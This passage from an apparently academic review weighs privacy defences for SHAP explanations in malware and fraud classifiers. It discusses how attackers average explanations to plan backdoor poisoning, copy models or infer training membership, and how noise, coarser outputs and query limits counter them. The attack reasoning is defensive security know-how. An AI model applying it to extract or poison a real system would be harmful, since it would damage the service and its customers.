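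*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) also adds noise to SHAP explanations, but its evidence is too weak to rely on. A membership attack's accuracy fell from 51.58% to 49.75% in a single run on 1,200 explanations, where the standard error is about 1.4 points. The stated privacy budget of 1.2 also does not follow from the method, which caps the Euclidean length of each explanation at 0.8 and adds Laplace noise scaled to that cap. Laplace noise must instead be scaled to the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between two explanations. With 40 features that sum is 10.1, which gives a budget of about 15.

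Their results illustrate a danger for defences against backdoors. The noise in each explanation has a typical length of about 6, more than seven times the cap, so a single noisy explanation should keep only slightly more of its top ten features than the two or three expected by chance. Gul and Homayounvala report that eight of the ten survive, probably because they ranked features over many explanations together, which averaged out most of the noise. If so, their noise ruins the explanation each customer receives but leaves a backdoor attacker's ranking largely intact.

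### Why the results cannot be ranked

The table sets these methods beside XRand, leaving out the fraud study.

| Method | What it protects | Where the noise enters | Measure of explanation quality | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRand | Top of the feature ranking | Stored exchanges, applied to every explanation | Log-odds after erasing the top 20% of features | Similar to SHAP at ε = 1 and 10 |
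| *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* | Training data and data used for the explanation | Fitting of each explanation | How closely the explanation fits | Proven rates of improvement |
| *DeepLeak* | Training-set membership | Released attributions, or none where it tunes settings | Stability | Average loss of 3.3% where stability fell |
| Allana, Dara and colleagues | Sensitive details of the user | Released attributions | Effect of removing features; sufficiency | Mostly unchanged |
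| Ezzeddine and colleagues | Training-set membership | Model training | Distance to the counterfactual; number of features changed | Distance stable; model accuracy down from 96% to 82% at ε = 1 |
| Dhaini and colleagues | Training texts | Texts, before training | Effect of removing or keeping top words, combined with F1 | 0.713 without privacy, 0.301–0.786 with it (news) |
| Allana, Fletcher and colleagues | Training-set membership | Labels in the trees | Shared features; change in thresholds | Overlap of 0.39–0.87 (10 trees), 0.88–1 (1,000 trees) |

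The quality measures can give conflicting results for the same change. If a defence halved every attribution, the top ten features would stay the same and stability would improve, but the squared error would be 25% of the sum of the squared original attributions. If it returned the same explanation for every file, stability would be perfect, but the top ten could be almost entirely wrong.

Privacy budgets are no easier to compare. Dhaini and colleagues tested three methods, with budgets of 1 to 3 per word, 118 to 165 per word or word fragment, and 500 to 1,500 per document, and they decline to compare the three. XRand's budget is different again because it concerns the exchange of features within one model's ranking.

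Attack scores also measure different things. Oksuz and colleagues point out that a copy that agrees with the original model 93% of the time and a membership attack with an AUC of 0.93 are different security failures. A fair comparison would test every defence on the same model and data, against the same attacks, and score the explanations on several measures. It would also include attackers who receive no explanations, to measure how much the explanations add to the leakage.

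### Why noise can stop one attack and miss another

Small changes to explanations may hardly affect an attacker trying to copy the model. In the copying attack that Oksuz and colleagues cite, simple perturbation of the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 to 0.65 percentage points. An explanation can look different to a person and still contain most of the information the copy learns from.

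Adding noise only to a model's confidence scores also fails to stop membership attacks that use explanations. The MemGuard defence alters these scores to confuse membership attacks but leaves explanations unchanged, and attacks that used explanations still reached AUCs of 0.872 to 0.885 against it.

Because XRand's tests covered only backdoors, Oksuz and colleagues class it as unvalidated against copying, membership inference and input recovery. It may not do much against input recovery, because ten exchanges leave more than 98% of EMBER's attributions exact. Someone with a stolen report could use those attributions to estimate most of the file's features as easily as before.

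Adding fresh noise to every explanation does little against a backdoor attacker, who can average it out, but it can work well against someone who has only one report about the person whose data they want.

### When the attacker and the user need the same information

Oksuz and colleagues suggest that a defence should remove the statistic the attack depends on and keep what the recipient needs. This is possible only to the extent that the two differ. A user wants the reasons for one decision, while a backdoor attacker wants each feature's average effect over many files. These are related because the average is part of every individual explanation.

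Suppose a feature's attribution averages $\mu$ over many files and varies around that average with standard deviation $s$. Its mean square is then $\mu^2+s^2$. A defence that subtracted the average from every explanation would hide it from anyone who adds explanations up, at the cost of a squared error of

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+s^2}$$

as a share of the original.

| Feature | Average attribution | Standard deviation | Squared error from hiding the average |
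|---|---|---|---|
| Consistently points to goodware | −0.6 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Varies from file to file | −0.05 | 0.5 | 1% |

Hiding the average barely reduces the faithfulness of explanations for a feature whose effect depends on the file. But an attacker following the combined strategy wants features that consistently point to goodware, and for those the average makes up most of each user's explanation. Hiding it therefore damages individual explanations most for the features that most interest the attacker.

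A service could also explain only "malicious" verdicts and list only the features that counted against the file. A customer with a blocked program may mainly need these malware-oriented features, while the attacker needs the goodware-oriented ones. Every number the service returned would be true, and the attacker could no longer add up the goodware-oriented attributions.

Such a service would still leak information about the model. In a linear model with independent features, an attacker who knows a feature's value and average can work out its weight from its attribution, and so which values would point to goodware. The service would also not help an analyst find out why malware passed as harmless.

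Developers looking for faults in a model often want the same ranking over many files that the attacker wants. If both receive the same explanations, no noise can hide the ranking from the attacker while showing it to developers, so the company has to distinguish between them by identity.

### Coarser explanations, query limits and restricted access

A company can also reveal less without adding noise. *DeepLeak* found that when SHAP explanations divided each image into fewer segments, they leaked less about whether the image was in the training data, but were also somewhat less useful. For malware, a service could add up the attributions within each group of features, such as imported functions or header fields, and report only the totals. The totals would still be correct, but a user would learn only that a program's imports looked suspicious, not which ones.

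An attacker could try to recover the missing detail by submitting altered copies of each file. With 17 editable features, the attacker would submit the original and 17 copies, each with one feature changed, so 800 files would take 14,400 requests instead of 800. If the service returns prediction scores, KernelSHAP would need at least 12,800 evaluations to estimate the same 17 attributions for these files, so grouping would remove most of the saving in queries that the explanations give the attacker.

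Query limits rely on an attacker needing many explanations when a customer may need only a few. In the earlier example, 800 explanations were enough to distinguish two features whose average attributions differed by 0.05. With 100 explanations, the attacker could reliably detect only differences of about 0.14, and with 10, only differences of about 0.45. The strongest goodware-oriented features stand out most, so a limit has to be very low to hide them.

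Oksuz and colleagues warn that some attacks need so few queries that they look like normal use. In one study, 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals were enough to build a copy of an income-prediction model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Query limits also don't protect stolen reports. Companies can reduce the risk of theft by encrypting stored explanations, deleting them after a set time, and recording who opens them.

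Restricting access keeps explanations fully faithful for authorised users. A company can give its own analysts unaltered SHAP values and aggregated rankings, and give each customer only the reasons for decisions about that customer's own files. An attacker can still become a customer, so the company would have to combine restricted access with a query limit or coarser explanations. Outside auditors of the whole model are harder to accommodate, because they need the aggregated ranking and the company has to trust them with it.
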